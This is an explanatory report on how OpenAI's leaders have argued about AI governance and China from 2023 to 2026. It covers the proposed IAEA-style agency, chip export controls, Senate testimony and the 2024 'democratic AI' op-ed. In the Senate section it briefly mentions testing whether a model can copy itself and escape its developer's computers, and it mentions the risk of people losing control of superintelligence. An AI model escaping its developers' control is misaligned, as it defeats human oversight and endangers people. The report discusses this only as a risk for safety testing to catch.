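# OpenAI's leaders on AI and China: from global cooperation to democracy against autocracy

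## Background: people, institutions and dates

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, the chatbot whose release in November 2022 set off the current commercial race in artificial intelligence. Since 2023 its leaders have taken public positions on how the United States and other countries, especially China, should handle superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in most fields. At first they called for an international agency with inspection powers and invited Chinese researchers to help make the technology safe. In 2024 and 2025 they urged the US government to stay ahead of China. In 2026 they again called for an international body, this time led by the United States and with China as a member.

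### The company and the people who speak for it

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. It added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money for computing power, and in October 2025 it reorganised so that the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds shares in the business. OpenAI said then that the foundation's stake gains value as the company succeeds, and that the foundation spends the money on philanthropy. The company's stated mission, repeated in its public policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026), is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity.

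That mission covers the whole world, but ChatGPT was unavailable in China from the start, as Bloomberg News' *OpenAI’s CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023) noted in reporting Altman's video address to a Beijing conference in June 2023. In a March 2025 filing to the White House, Lehane (2025) wrote that OpenAI had more than 400 million users. In a second letter, Lehane (2025) wrote that the weekly figure had passed 800 million by October.

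Altman has been chief executive throughout this period, apart from a few days in November 2023 when the board dismissed and then reinstated him. He signed or delivered most of the statements relevant to this report and sometimes promoted them in interviews, as he did with Axios (2024) just before his Washington Post op-ed about AI and authoritarian governments. Brockman is a co-founder and the company's president. In May 2023 he told an audience in San Francisco that the approach of superintelligence called for international cooperation (Goldman Sachs, *OpenAI co-founder says international cooperation is needed as we move toward ‘superintelligence’*, 2023).

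Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the board members who voted to remove Altman. He wrote the company's first proposal for an international agency, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), with Altman and Brockman. In May 2024 he left and started a rival laboratory, Safe Superintelligence. He had gone before Altman published the 2024 op-ed, so some of what looks like a change of mind at OpenAI could be a change in who was speaking for the company. Jakub Pachocki succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, and he and Altman returned to the idea of an international organisation in *Built for broad benefit* (2026).

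Chris Lehane manages OpenAI's relations with governments as its Chief Global Affairs Officer, the title he used in September 2026 (Lehane, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). He is a political strategist who worked in Bill Clinton's White House and later led policy at Airbnb. He joined OpenAI in 2024, so he had no part in the 2023 proposal, but his name is on both of the 2025 letters to the White House. He has also made some of the company's most direct remarks on China. At a press briefing in May 2026, he said that OpenAI would support a US-led global AI governance body that included China (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China*, 2026). A month later he briefed reporters after Altman's lunch with the leaders of the G7, the group of large advanced economies (Semafor, *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for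 advanced models*, 2026).

### The International Atomic Energy Agency

OpenAI's leaders have repeatedly cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. In the 2023 proposal, they asked for "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful AI projects. Altman made the comparison again in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), and in a Financial Times op-ed that July. By then he was also citing aviation safety rules and international financial standards, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

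The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957 and is based in Vienna. A conference of all members, a smaller Board of Governors and a secretariat run it. *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, a profile by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes the agency's two jobs as promoting the peaceful use of atomic energy and applying "safeguards", the checks that show whether a country is diverting nuclear material to weapons. NTI's latest count, from spring 2026, lists 179 members and 16 non-members. Most of the non-members are very small states, but North Korea is an important exception.

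Inspectors' right of entry comes from a separate agreement between the agency and each state, not from membership alone. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise to accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all their nuclear material. The state must keep accounts of that material, report them and admit inspectors, according to IAEA guidance. The inspectors check the accounts against what they find and install seals and cameras that keep working after they leave. In 2024 they carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities, according to an IAEA release.

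A system based on checking states' accounts can miss material that a state never declares. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War exposed this gap. In 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, a second agreement that gives inspectors wider access to information and sites. According to the IAEA, this access helps it draw conclusions about undeclared activity too. States may decline to sign the protocol. Of the 190 states under safeguards in 2024, 182 had comprehensive agreements and 137 of those also had the protocol, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Among the states with both, the agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75. For 61 others, it reached that conclusion only about the material they had declared.

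The remaining eight states are a problem for anyone who wants to copy the design. According to the IAEA (2015), five have "voluntary offer" agreements and three have agreements limited to particular items. The three are India, Israel and Pakistan. The five are the nuclear powers that the treaty recognises, including the United States and China, and each chooses which civilian facilities to open to inspection. So the two countries with the most advanced AI are also among those the IAEA has the least right to inspect.

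The IAEA also cannot punish anyone. If its Board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it reports the matter to the UN Security Council, where the same five states hold vetoes. The agency does not ration nuclear technology, so a country under full safeguards may build as many reactors as it likes.

### Export controls and the diffusion rule

Export controls are government limits on selling sensitive goods and technology abroad. In AI, the most important of these goods are chips. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia and manufactured in Taiwan. The factories depend on equipment from a handful of firms in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. This concentration gives the US government leverage over chips that it lacks over software or ideas.

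In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China chips above set performance levels or the machinery to make advanced chips. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. Nvidia responded with slightly slower models for Chinese customers, and a year later the department widened the rules to include those. It has changed the limits several times since, sometimes tightening them and sometimes loosening them. In April 2025 it imposed a licence requirement on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and that December President Donald Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the more powerful H200.

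Controls aimed at one country leave a question about all the others, since a Chinese firm can buy chips through a third country or rent them there. The Biden administration tried to settle this in its last week with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, which it announced on 13 January 2025. The rule sorted the world into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 close allies could obtain chips almost freely.
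- Most other countries, including India, Poland and Israel, faced a national cap, in most cases about 50,000 top-end chips through 2027, with exceptions for approved data-centre operators.
- China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could obtain none.

The rule also restricted exports of the most powerful closed models' weights, the numbers a developer would need to run a copy.

Almost none of this rule took effect. In a March 2025 filing, OpenAI asked the government to keep the three tiers but redraw them. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Commerce Department, now under Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The administration has since negotiated chip sales with individual governments, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

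### Why both governments treat AI as power

A single advanced AI model can write software, speed up research, sift intelligence and look for weaknesses in another country's computer networks. Few earlier technologies were so directly useful to both an economy and an army, and American and Chinese officials have planned for both uses.

A January 2025 executive order, which Lehane quoted at the start of the March filing, made it US policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on the use of AI in national security. It orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. In September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States led China "by a lot" and meant to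 keep it that way, and he rejected a global attempt to regulate AI (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). This is a difficulty for OpenAI, because its 2026 proposal needs the US government to lead the kind of effort that Trump was rejecting.

In 2017, China's State Council issued a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. OpenAI's leaders often cite that date. According to Fortune (2024), Altman noted in the 2024 op-ed that China planned to lead the world in AI by 2030. In the March 2025 filing, Lehane presented the plan's national ambition as a race, describing a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

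China has also been setting up an international AI body, which would compete with any led by the US. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with a likely headquarters in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues report that a year later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it.

Tanner and colleagues cite a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The estimate measures hardware, so it is a weaker guide to how good each country's models are.

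The two governments have kept talking despite their rivalry. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and an account from Fudan University (2026), one of China's leading state universities, credited the meeting with moving AI into a more practical channel of dialogue. Ruberry (2026) notes in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* that by September US officials were exploring a hotline with China for AI matters.

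### The main statements, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Speaker | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | Propose an international authority, modelled on the IAEA, for superintelligence projects | OpenAI |
| 10 June 2023 | Altman | Asks China, by video to a Beijing conference, to help shape AI safety rules | Bloomberg News |
| 25 July 2024 | Altman | Calls in the Washington Post for a US-led coalition to keep AI democratic | Fortune |
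| 13 January 2025 | OpenAI | Publishes an Economic Blueprint for extending US leadership in AI | OpenAI |
| 13 March 2025 | Lehane | Sends the White House proposals for its AI Action Plan | Lehane |
| 27 October 2025 | Lehane | Urges the White House to close an "electron gap" with China in power generation | Lehane |
| 19 February 2026 | Altman | Proposes an IAEA-like body at a summit in New Delhi | Outlook India |
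| 13 May 2026 | Lehane | Backs a US-led global body with China as a member | Bloomberg Government |
| 8 June 2026 | Altman, Pachocki | Call for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown | Altman and Pachocki |
| 17 June 2026 | Altman | Pitches a standards forum to G7 leaders in France | Semafor |
| 1 July 2026 | Altman | Sets out the US-led forum in the Financial Times | SiliconANGLE |
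| 9 September 2026 | Lehane | Calls for mandatory US safety rules and compatible global standards | Lehane |
| 21 September 2026 | OpenAI | Asks the United States to lead a coalition on AI standards | Ruberry |
| 23 September 2026 | Altman | Asks the UN Security Council for international standards and incident reporting | ABC News |

In its January 2025 blueprint, OpenAI (2025) used the term "democratic AI" for AI that the United States and its partners build on principles the company calls democratic. The newest statement is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal for shared safety standards that Altman and Brockman signed on 30 November 2026.

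OpenAI's leaders turned towards national competition in 2024 and back towards an international institution in 2026, though a different one from the agency they had first proposed. They may have changed their beliefs about China or AI, or they may have kept their beliefs and adapted their argument to new audiences and a growing business.

Officials in Beijing cannot see Altman's motives, so they have to judge by OpenAI's statements and conduct. They must ask whether a company that wanted cooperation would have spoken and acted differently from one that only wanted to win.

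## The 2023 case for an international agency

In less than four weeks in 2023, Altman argued for international control of advanced AI to three audiences. He testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May, published the proposal for an IAEA-style agency with Brockman and Sutskever on 22 May, and spoke by video to a conference in Beijing on 10 June. He wanted roughly the same thing each time, but the role he gave the United States varied. He told senators it should lead, but left it out of the written proposal.

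### The proposal of 22 May

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever based the proposal on a forecast in OpenAI's post that within ten years AI could outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest companies. They thought superintelligence would go further still and might threaten humanity's existence. Most safety rules follow an accident, but the three men argued that people have to act before a risk of this size causes harm. They gave nuclear energy and synthetic biology as earlier examples of the same problem.

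They also doubted that anyone could prevent superintelligence, because the benefits would be enormous, the cost of building it was falling every year, and more and more groups were trying. They wrote that stopping every group would take something like worldwide surveillance, and that even this might fail.

The case rests mostly on the beliefs that superintelligence is dangerous whoever builds it and that somebody will build it. If both are true, rules for one company or one country will not be enough. A laboratory that spends an extra year testing its system falls a year behind a competitor that skips the tests, and a government that restrains its own industry risks falling behind other countries. If the same limit applies to everyone, being careful no longer puts a company or country at a disadvantage.

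Altman and his co-authors suggested two ways to get such a limit. Major governments could set up a joint project and fold many existing efforts into it, or the leading developers could agree to cap how much the best systems' capability grows each year, with a new organisation to back the agreement. A joint project would end the race by bringing the competitors together, but it would also concentrate the technology, and they did not say who would be in charge of it.

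A yearly cap would leave the companies independent, but it needs a unit of measurement, and OpenAI's leaders did not offer one. Computing power is the obvious candidate because a regulator can count chips, but it is a rough measure. If the rule let the largest training run double in size each year, and researchers learned in the same year to get the same result from half the computing power, systems would improve as if the run had quadrupled.

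The agency would have authority over any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, demand audits and test whether systems met safety standards. It could also restrict how widely a developer released a system and set the level of security around it. OpenAI's leaders modelled the agency on the IAEA but wanted it to be stronger, since the IAEA has no comparable power to hold back a technology that passes inspection.

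The agency would find the projects by tracking computing power and energy use, which the three thought gave "some hope" that the plan was workable. A leading training run uses its chips for weeks or months and draws electricity on an industrial scale. An inspector who knows where the chips went and who is using the power can spot a large project without seeing its code. Goldman Sachs reported that Brockman also asked that week for a body with "insight into super-large training runs".

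Companies could start before there was a treaty by voluntarily adopting some of what an agency might one day require, and individual countries could then write it into their own rules. That way, companies and governments would learn which tests work before anyone fixed them in international law. But the plan is weakest in the voluntary stage, because a careful company takes on burdens that its competitors can avoid.

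The proposal exempted weaker models, which companies and open-source projects could keep building without licences or audits. The three men thought the risks of existing systems were in line with those of other internet technologies. Brockman said he was thinking of systems several large jumps beyond models like GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, and not necessarily of GPT-4 itself.

They also wanted the agency to deal only with existential risk and to leave other questions, including what an AI may say, to each country. This limit is important if China is to join. In April 2023 the Chinese internet regulator had published draft rules for services like ChatGPT, and Beijing was not going to let a foreign body decide what a chatbot could tell Chinese users. Washington would not have accepted that for American users either. An agency confined to dangers that both governments share needs much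 less political agreement.

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever did not name China or the United States, and wrote instead of "major governments around the world". They used the word "democratically" to describe how people everywhere should set the limits on AI systems, but admitted that they did not yet know how to organise such a vote.

### What Altman told the Senate

Six days earlier, Altman had made the same case for a national agency at a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing. The official transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows an unusually friendly hearing. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies coming to senators to plead for regulation.

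Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific rules. Altman said he would create an agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and revoke licences when necessary. He would write safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. He would also require independent experts to check whether a model met the standards.

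Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman on where the threshold should fall. Altman said the easiest threshold to set would be based on the amount of computing power that goes into a model, although it would have to change as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred one based on what a model can do, which he thought would be harder to define but more accurate. He gave two examples offhand: a model that can manipulate what people believe or do, and one that can help create new biological agents.

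Altman was less clear about whether he wanted licences for anything OpenAI was then selling. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether "these tools you're creating" should have a licence, Altman said yes. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked what a licensing scheme would look like, he said it was for future systems approaching artificial general intelligence, not for what models could do at the time. The post of 22 May confirmed the second answer.

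In his opening statement, Altman also told the senators that powerful AI had to be developed with democratic values in mind, "and this means that U.S. leadership is ...", a point he and his co-authors left out of the post. In the longer written version, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) committed OpenAI to helping policymakers maintain that leadership in key areas. He also asked them to consider how to apply licensing worldwide and to look at possible forms of joint oversight by several governments.

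He treated these aims as compatible. Durbin had pointed out that a US agency could do nothing about AI from abroad, and that AI was in private hands, whereas government had been involved in nuclear technology from the start. Altman replied that the United States should act first but that "we do need something global", though he conceded that this sounded naive. He thought it feasible because of the IAEA precedent, the chip supply chain, the small number of competitive processors and the US government's power over the companies involved. He said these advantages would allow the United States to set standards that other countries would need to follow.

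That approach is more coercive than the one in the post. The standards would be international, but other countries would follow them partly because they needed American technology.

China came up twice in Altman's exchanges with senators. Graham told him that a world organisation would never get this right without dealing with "the China part of it". Altman replied that the controls needed to have global effect but did not necessarily have to come from a world organisation. When Senator Peter Welch asked about the perils of a new agency, Altman first said that it might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress".

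Altman was already citing competition with China in May 2023. He told a Senate hearing that badly designed regulation risked losing ground to China, though he spent most of the hearing asking for regulation. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he said that to keep winning, the country needed sensible rules that did "not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

Altman already opposed the six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 that an open letter had called for. One witness said about 27,000 people had signed it. When Senator Josh Hawley asked Altman whether he agreed with the letter, he said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. But he preferred audits and safety tests to a "calendar-clock pause", because nobody had said what would happen when the six months ran out. He expected that OpenAI would at some point find something it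 did not understand and would have to pause then. This fits with the yearly cap he proposed the following week, which would set a steady pace for everyone.

### The Beijing address

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute, held the conference on 10 June. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the academy private in *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023), but Bloomberg News reported that it has the support of China's Ministry of Science and Technology and Beijing's city government. The ministry sent a vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, to give a keynote the day before Altman spoke. Wu later led China's delegation to the AI summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park, according to *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*, a translation by the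 Washington think tank CSIS. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* noted that a deputy mayor of Beijing also spoke.

The academy is also one of OpenAI's competitors. Brad Smith, the president of OpenAI's largest investor, Microsoft, had named it one of the three leading AI organisations. At the same conference it gave away a family of its language models, the largest with 33 billion parameters, according to Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023). Altman was therefore talking to Chinese researchers, and through them to officials and people building rival systems.

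According to Synced, he wanted countries to agree on uniform international norms through a process that included all of them. He also wanted them to build verifiable trust that developers of powerful systems were working safely. He admitted that this was ambitious and proposed starting with scientists, who could share more about safety advances while respecting intellectual property. TechHQ's *OpenAI calls for collaboration with China on AI regulations* quoted him as saying, "I really hope Chinese AI researchers will make great contributions here."

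His reason for including them was alignment, the problem of making an AI system do what its makers intend. He said that China had some of the best AI talent in the world, and that the problem was so difficult that it "requires the best minds from around the world". This may be the best argument in the 2023 position. Unlike a better weapon, which a country gains by keeping secret, a method for controlling a superintelligence benefits the country that discovers it if rivals use it too, because an uncontrolled system built by a rival would also threaten that country.

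Sharing safety techniques can also help competitors, as Altman's Senate testimony illustrates. He described how OpenAI has people rate a model's answers and uses the ratings to make its responses "safer and more useful". A Chinese laboratory that learned this technique from OpenAI would get a safer model and a better product. Altman's condition about intellectual property let each company decide how much to share, and companies competing for business have reasons to share little.

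He said that OpenAI planned to open-source more of its models as part of its safety work, Bloomberg News reported, but he named no model or date. OpenAI did not publish the weights of a new large language model until August 2025. The promise is also hard to reconcile with the proposed agency, since an inspector cannot recall a model that anyone can download. The two are compatible only if developers release weaker models openly and keep those above the threshold closed, as the May proposal did.

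Altman spoke about the rivalry between the two countries only in general terms. He said that great powers had their differences but had found ways to cooperate even in the most difficult times, and he again cited the IAEA. The Global Times set these remarks beside the American chip controls of October 2022. It also interviewed Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, who thought that some cooperation might be possible but that geopolitical tension would make an international rule hard to reach. Altman's Senate testimony strengthens Wang's point. Altman had told senators that American power over the chip supply made global standards practical, but from Beijing's perspective, Washington had been using that power against China for eight months.

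Some American conservatives objected to the invitation. HotAir's *OpenAI CEO pushes for "global cooperation" with CCP on AI* (2023) described Altman as seeking knowledge-sharing partners that included "a major geopolitical adversary". ETCentric's *Altman Calls on China to Participate in Global AI Rulemaking* reported that speakers from Huawei and iFlytek, both under US sanctions, were also on the programme. But about a dozen prominent Americans and Britons took part, including scientists who had spent the spring warning about AI, and staff from Nvidia and Anthropic also spoke. Altman's appearance there in June 2023 was therefore fairly ordinary for someone in his position.

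### The Geneva meetings

OpenAI also talked to Chinese experts in private. In January 2024 the Financial Times revealed that OpenAI and two other North American AI companies, Anthropic and Cohere, had sent scientists and policy experts to two confidential meetings in Geneva, in July and October 2023. Governments knew about the meetings, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. Firstpost (2024) reported that the Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions, and that the subjects included the spread of misinformation and the safe development of more advanced systems.

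The meetings are better evidence of interest in cooperation than the speech, because a company that wants only to look cooperative has little reason to join meetings the public doesn't hear about. The meetings were still a modest step. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, which were among the Chinese companies building large models, did not attend, and Google DeepMind was briefed but did not attend either, according to DailyAI. Professors can discuss their concerns and exchange research, but they cannot commit a Chinese company to an inspection.

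Chinese and Western groups have held about a dozen unofficial dialogues like this one since 2023, according to a September 2026 column in the Jewish World Review.

### The IAEA comparison and its critics

Critics first attacked the comparison with the IAEA. Within days of the proposal, Quartz pointed out that North Korea had joined the IAEA in 1974, left it in 1994 and expelled its inspectors, and that the agency's head had complained in 2019 about tight budgets as nuclear technology spread. At the Senate hearing, Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, had listed the IAEA among regulators with more failures than successes. He warned that the companies' scientists would outmaneuver any new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

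Altman's answer to Durbin also works here. Countries have done something like this before, so it is possible. An agency can be worth having even if it sometimes fails. But North Korea is a bad precedent for this risk. The IAEA's failure there left the world with one more nuclear state, which other states have so far deterred. If OpenAI's leaders were right about superintelligence, a single project that escaped the inspectors could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

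A deeper objection is that software is much harder to inspect than uranium. Enriching uranium takes large plants and leaves physical traces, and inspectors can weigh the material and seal it. A finished AI model is a file that a thief or a careless employee can copy in hours, and the copy works as well as the original. Even with the file in hand, nobody can tell what a large model can do by looking at its numbers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman, told the senators that even the makers of these systems did not entirely understand how they worked.

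Altman and his co-authors proposed tracking hardware to address part of this problem. Chips are physical and a large data centre is difficult to hide, so this is a good way to find a big training run before it ends. It does much less to control copies of a finished model, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The agency would have to rely on its power over security to control those copies, and use that power before the model leaked.

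The hardware is also getting easier to obtain. In the same post, the three men wrote that the cost of building superintelligence was falling each year and that the number of groups working on it was rising fast. If so, a fixed threshold of computing power would gradually stop covering the dangerous projects. Altman told Ossoff that the threshold might have to come down as methods improved. But each reduction would give the agency more projects to watch, and its work would eventually begin to resemble the worldwide surveillance that he and his co-authors thought might not work.

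The best defence of the agency is that it need not be permanent. The first superintelligent systems will probably be the most expensive ever built, so only a few companies or governments will be able to afford them. Inspectors could plausibly monitor so few developers. If those developers solved alignment during that period, later, cheaper projects could use the same method. The proposal makes most sense as a way to gain time for research, which is one reason Altman's appeal to Chinese scientists had practical importance.

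Quartz also complained, fairly, that it was unclear which models would be exempt. Neither the post nor the testimony gave a numerical threshold, and people could disagree about whether a model had either of the two abilities Altman gave Ossoff as examples. One was the ability to influence what someone believes, which a model might already have had in 2023.

### Whether OpenAI was helping itself

Other critics asked who would benefit. Rules that are expensive to follow can protect companies that already lead a market, as OpenAI did. Marcus warned the senators about regulatory capture, in which an agency ends up serving the industry it oversees, and about burdens so heavy that "only the big players can do it". Hawley thought capture usually happened in Washington, and suggested letting people who had been harmed sue the companies instead.

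Altman had raised the problem himself just before Marcus did. He told Welch that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and warned against a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". The May proposal's exemption for weaker models follows from this. A licence required only for frontier models would apply to the leaders first and leave start-ups and university researchers alone, so the proposal does not fit the crude version of the charge, that OpenAI wanted to hamper small competitors with regulation.

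A subtler version of the regulatory capture argument fits better. A start-up that grew large enough to challenge OpenAI would cross the threshold and need a licence under standards that OpenAI had helped to write. Altman offered to send Kennedy a list of dangerous abilities to test for, and when Kennedy asked whether anyone was qualified to run the agency, Altman offered to send names too. Senators needed expert advice and he was an obvious person to give it, but capture tends to begin with companies giving this kind of advice on their own regulation.

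OpenAI had a commercial reason to want global rules. Marcus, who favoured an international agency, told Durbin that companies would welcome one because it would spare them from training a separate, expensive model for every country. Altman spoke next and echoed his support. The safety argument could still be right, since a policy can be good for both the world and the company that suggests it. But the request alone is weak evidence of OpenAI's motive, as is Altman's statement to Kennedy that he held no equity in the company.

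In May 2023 OpenAI offered to accept strict control of systems that neither it nor anyone else had built, while describing the risks of its current products as ordinary. The offer therefore didn't require the company to give up anything at the time.

The European Union was then writing an AI Act that would cover products already on sale. In London in late May, days after the Senate hearing, Altman said that OpenAI could pull out of the EU if the law passed as proposed. According to Bloomberg News, the disputed provisions would hold companies accountable for how their systems are used. Within days, Altman said that OpenAI had no plans to leave. In June, citing European Commission documents, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied on the Act in 2022. The company had argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as "high risk", a label that brings heavier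 legal duties. OpenAI responded that policymakers had asked for its comments.

The EU's AI Act was the most advanced attempt by any Western government to bind AI companies by law, and OpenAI worked to narrow it while asking Washington and the world for rules that were years away. OpenAI could defend this as consistent. Its leaders had always said that the strictest rules should apply to future systems of extreme power, and a law that treated GPT-3 as high-risk set the threshold far lower than they thought sensible. Someone who believes that superintelligence is the main danger can reasonably think that the EU was regulating the wrong thing.

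## The 2024 case for a democratic coalition

In the Washington Post's *Who will control the future of AI?* (2024), published on 25 July, Altman called for a coalition of democracies that would keep the United States ahead of authoritarian governments. He had proposed an international agency fourteen months earlier. The day before the article appeared, he said, "We need the democratic — small 'd' democratic — world to win here," according to Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024).

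GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* described the argument as an old one with more detailed policies attached. That is about right. Altman had told senators in 2023 that American leadership was critical, though he spent most of that hearing on licences and safety tests and only made leadership his main point in 2024.

### The argument

The op-ed's reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

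1. Either the United States and its allies will spread AI's benefits, or authoritarian states and movements will use AI to entrench their power. "There is no third option."
2. The United States is ahead, but it could lose its lead because authoritarian governments will spend enormous sums to overtake it.
3. If they do, they will keep most of AI's benefits to themselves, force foreign companies to share user data, and find new ways to spy on their citizens or attack other countries' computers.
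4. The United States should therefore lead a coalition of like-minded countries and keep it in front.

As evidence of authoritarian ambition, Altman cited China's 2030 target and Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever wins the AI race will "become the ruler of the world". *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, dates the remark to 2017. Altman gave no figures for either government's spending.

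He also left out superintelligence and the possibility that people might lose control of AI. In 2023 he and his co-authors had warned of systems with "power beyond any technology yet created", but in the op-ed he said AI was as momentous as electricity or the internet. The main danger in the op-ed was that the wrong government would get ahead. Staying ahead is a safety measure against that danger, but it offers little protection from an unsafe system that threatens everyone no matter who builds it.

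### The four demands

Altman began with security. He wanted companies and the government to protect data centres from hackers who might steal model weights or training data. A rival who copies the weights gets the product of a very expensive training run without paying for it, so a country can lose its lead through a single theft.

Altman wrote that "infrastructure is destiny when it comes to AI" and credited America's lead partly to its early investment in fibre-optic and coaxial cable. He wanted public-private partnerships to build many more data centres and power plants, and he wanted the country to train more engineers and researchers.

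Altman used "commercial diplomacy" to mean a policy on who may buy or host American AI, and on what terms. He asked Washington to be clear about export controls and foreign investment, and to decide which chips, training data and code could be kept in data centres abroad, since some code might be too sensitive to leave the country. He thought other governments' desire for access to AI would help bring them into the coalition. He also wanted developers in those countries to have open-source models. Open models fit poorly with his worry about theft, because Chinese developers can download them too. Offering them makes sense only for models whose release to China would do the United States little harm.

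Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, agrees with Altman about the authoritarian threat but puts more weight on keeping chips out of China. The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* contrasted Altman's plan to win by spreading AI with Amodei's plan to win by withholding hardware. It also observed that friendly states in need of American AI are roughly OpenAI's market.

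Finally, Altman called for new ways to set global norms on AI, with a focus on safety and a role for poorer countries. He wrote that this would require the United States to "engage with China and maintain an ongoing dialogue".

Altman asked companies to secure their systems but did not propose licensing or compulsory safety tests, though he had recommended both to the Senate. GZERO Media detected an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* the same day. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and export controls but called those measures insufficient.

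### What remained of the international agency

Altman still mentioned the IAEA, but as "just one potential model". He put two others beside it.

One of Altman's proposals was a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Britain and the United States had announced theirs in November 2023, and Japan followed in early 2024. That May, ten countries and the European Union, but not China, agreed in Seoul to link their work. Altman suggested adding an investment fund to help countries expand their computing capacity if they committed to "democratic AI protocols", which he did not define. The International Atomic Energy Agency offers a similar bargain over nuclear technology. But the institutes relied largely on companies' cooperation to test models and could not stop a release.

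The other model was the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, or ICANN. The internet works as a single network partly because everyone uses the same master list of domain endings, such as .com and .cn. Until the late 1990s Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, managed much of this system under US government contracts. As the internet became more commercial, the Clinton administration asked for a private body to take over, and ICANN was founded in California in 1998 as a non-profit.

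The US Commerce Department kept the final say over changes to the master list until 2016, though it had expected to give up that role by 2000. China and other governments objected to American control, and some wanted a UN agency to take over. Objections grew in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. In 2014 the US government said it would give up the role, provided no government or intergovernmental body replaced it. Governments, including China's, now advise ICANN through a committee.

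This history is partly encouraging, because the United States set up an institution for a technology it dominated, its rivals took part, and the United States eventually gave up its special position. But that took 18 years, and ICANN has a much easier job than an AI safety agency would, since it does not have to inspect anyone or hold anyone back. Almost everyone has a reason to cooperate with ICANN because a country that abandons the common list makes its own websites harder to reach, whereas a developer that ignores a safety limit may get ahead of those that obey it.

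ICANN has not made the internet democratic either. Altman described its core mission as maximising access in support of an open and democratic global community, but its formal mission is narrower, to keep the naming and addressing system stable and secure. China uses the same naming and addressing system as everyone else and has still built the world's most elaborate system of internet censorship. An AI body modelled on ICANN could include China, but it would do little to stop the surveillance Altman was warning about.

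The op-ed still supported dialogue with China and mentioned the IAEA, but it no longer proposed a threshold, audits or the power to restrict a dangerous system.

### Is there really no third option?

If Altman was right about what authoritarian governments would do with a lead, the United States should not want them to have one. But his claim that there is "no third option" also depends on one side pulling decisively ahead and the winner settling how the rest of the world uses AI.

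His own 2023 proposal is a counterexample, because under it rival countries could keep building AI within limits that inspectors check, without either side controlling the other. The call for dialogue with China makes little sense unless an agreement like this is possible.

A more charitable reading is that someone will always have the best AI systems, and that it should be a democracy. This is reasonable and compatible with an agreement, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while each tried to stay ahead. But this reading allows many possible futures, which differ in how large the lead is and what rules both sides accept.

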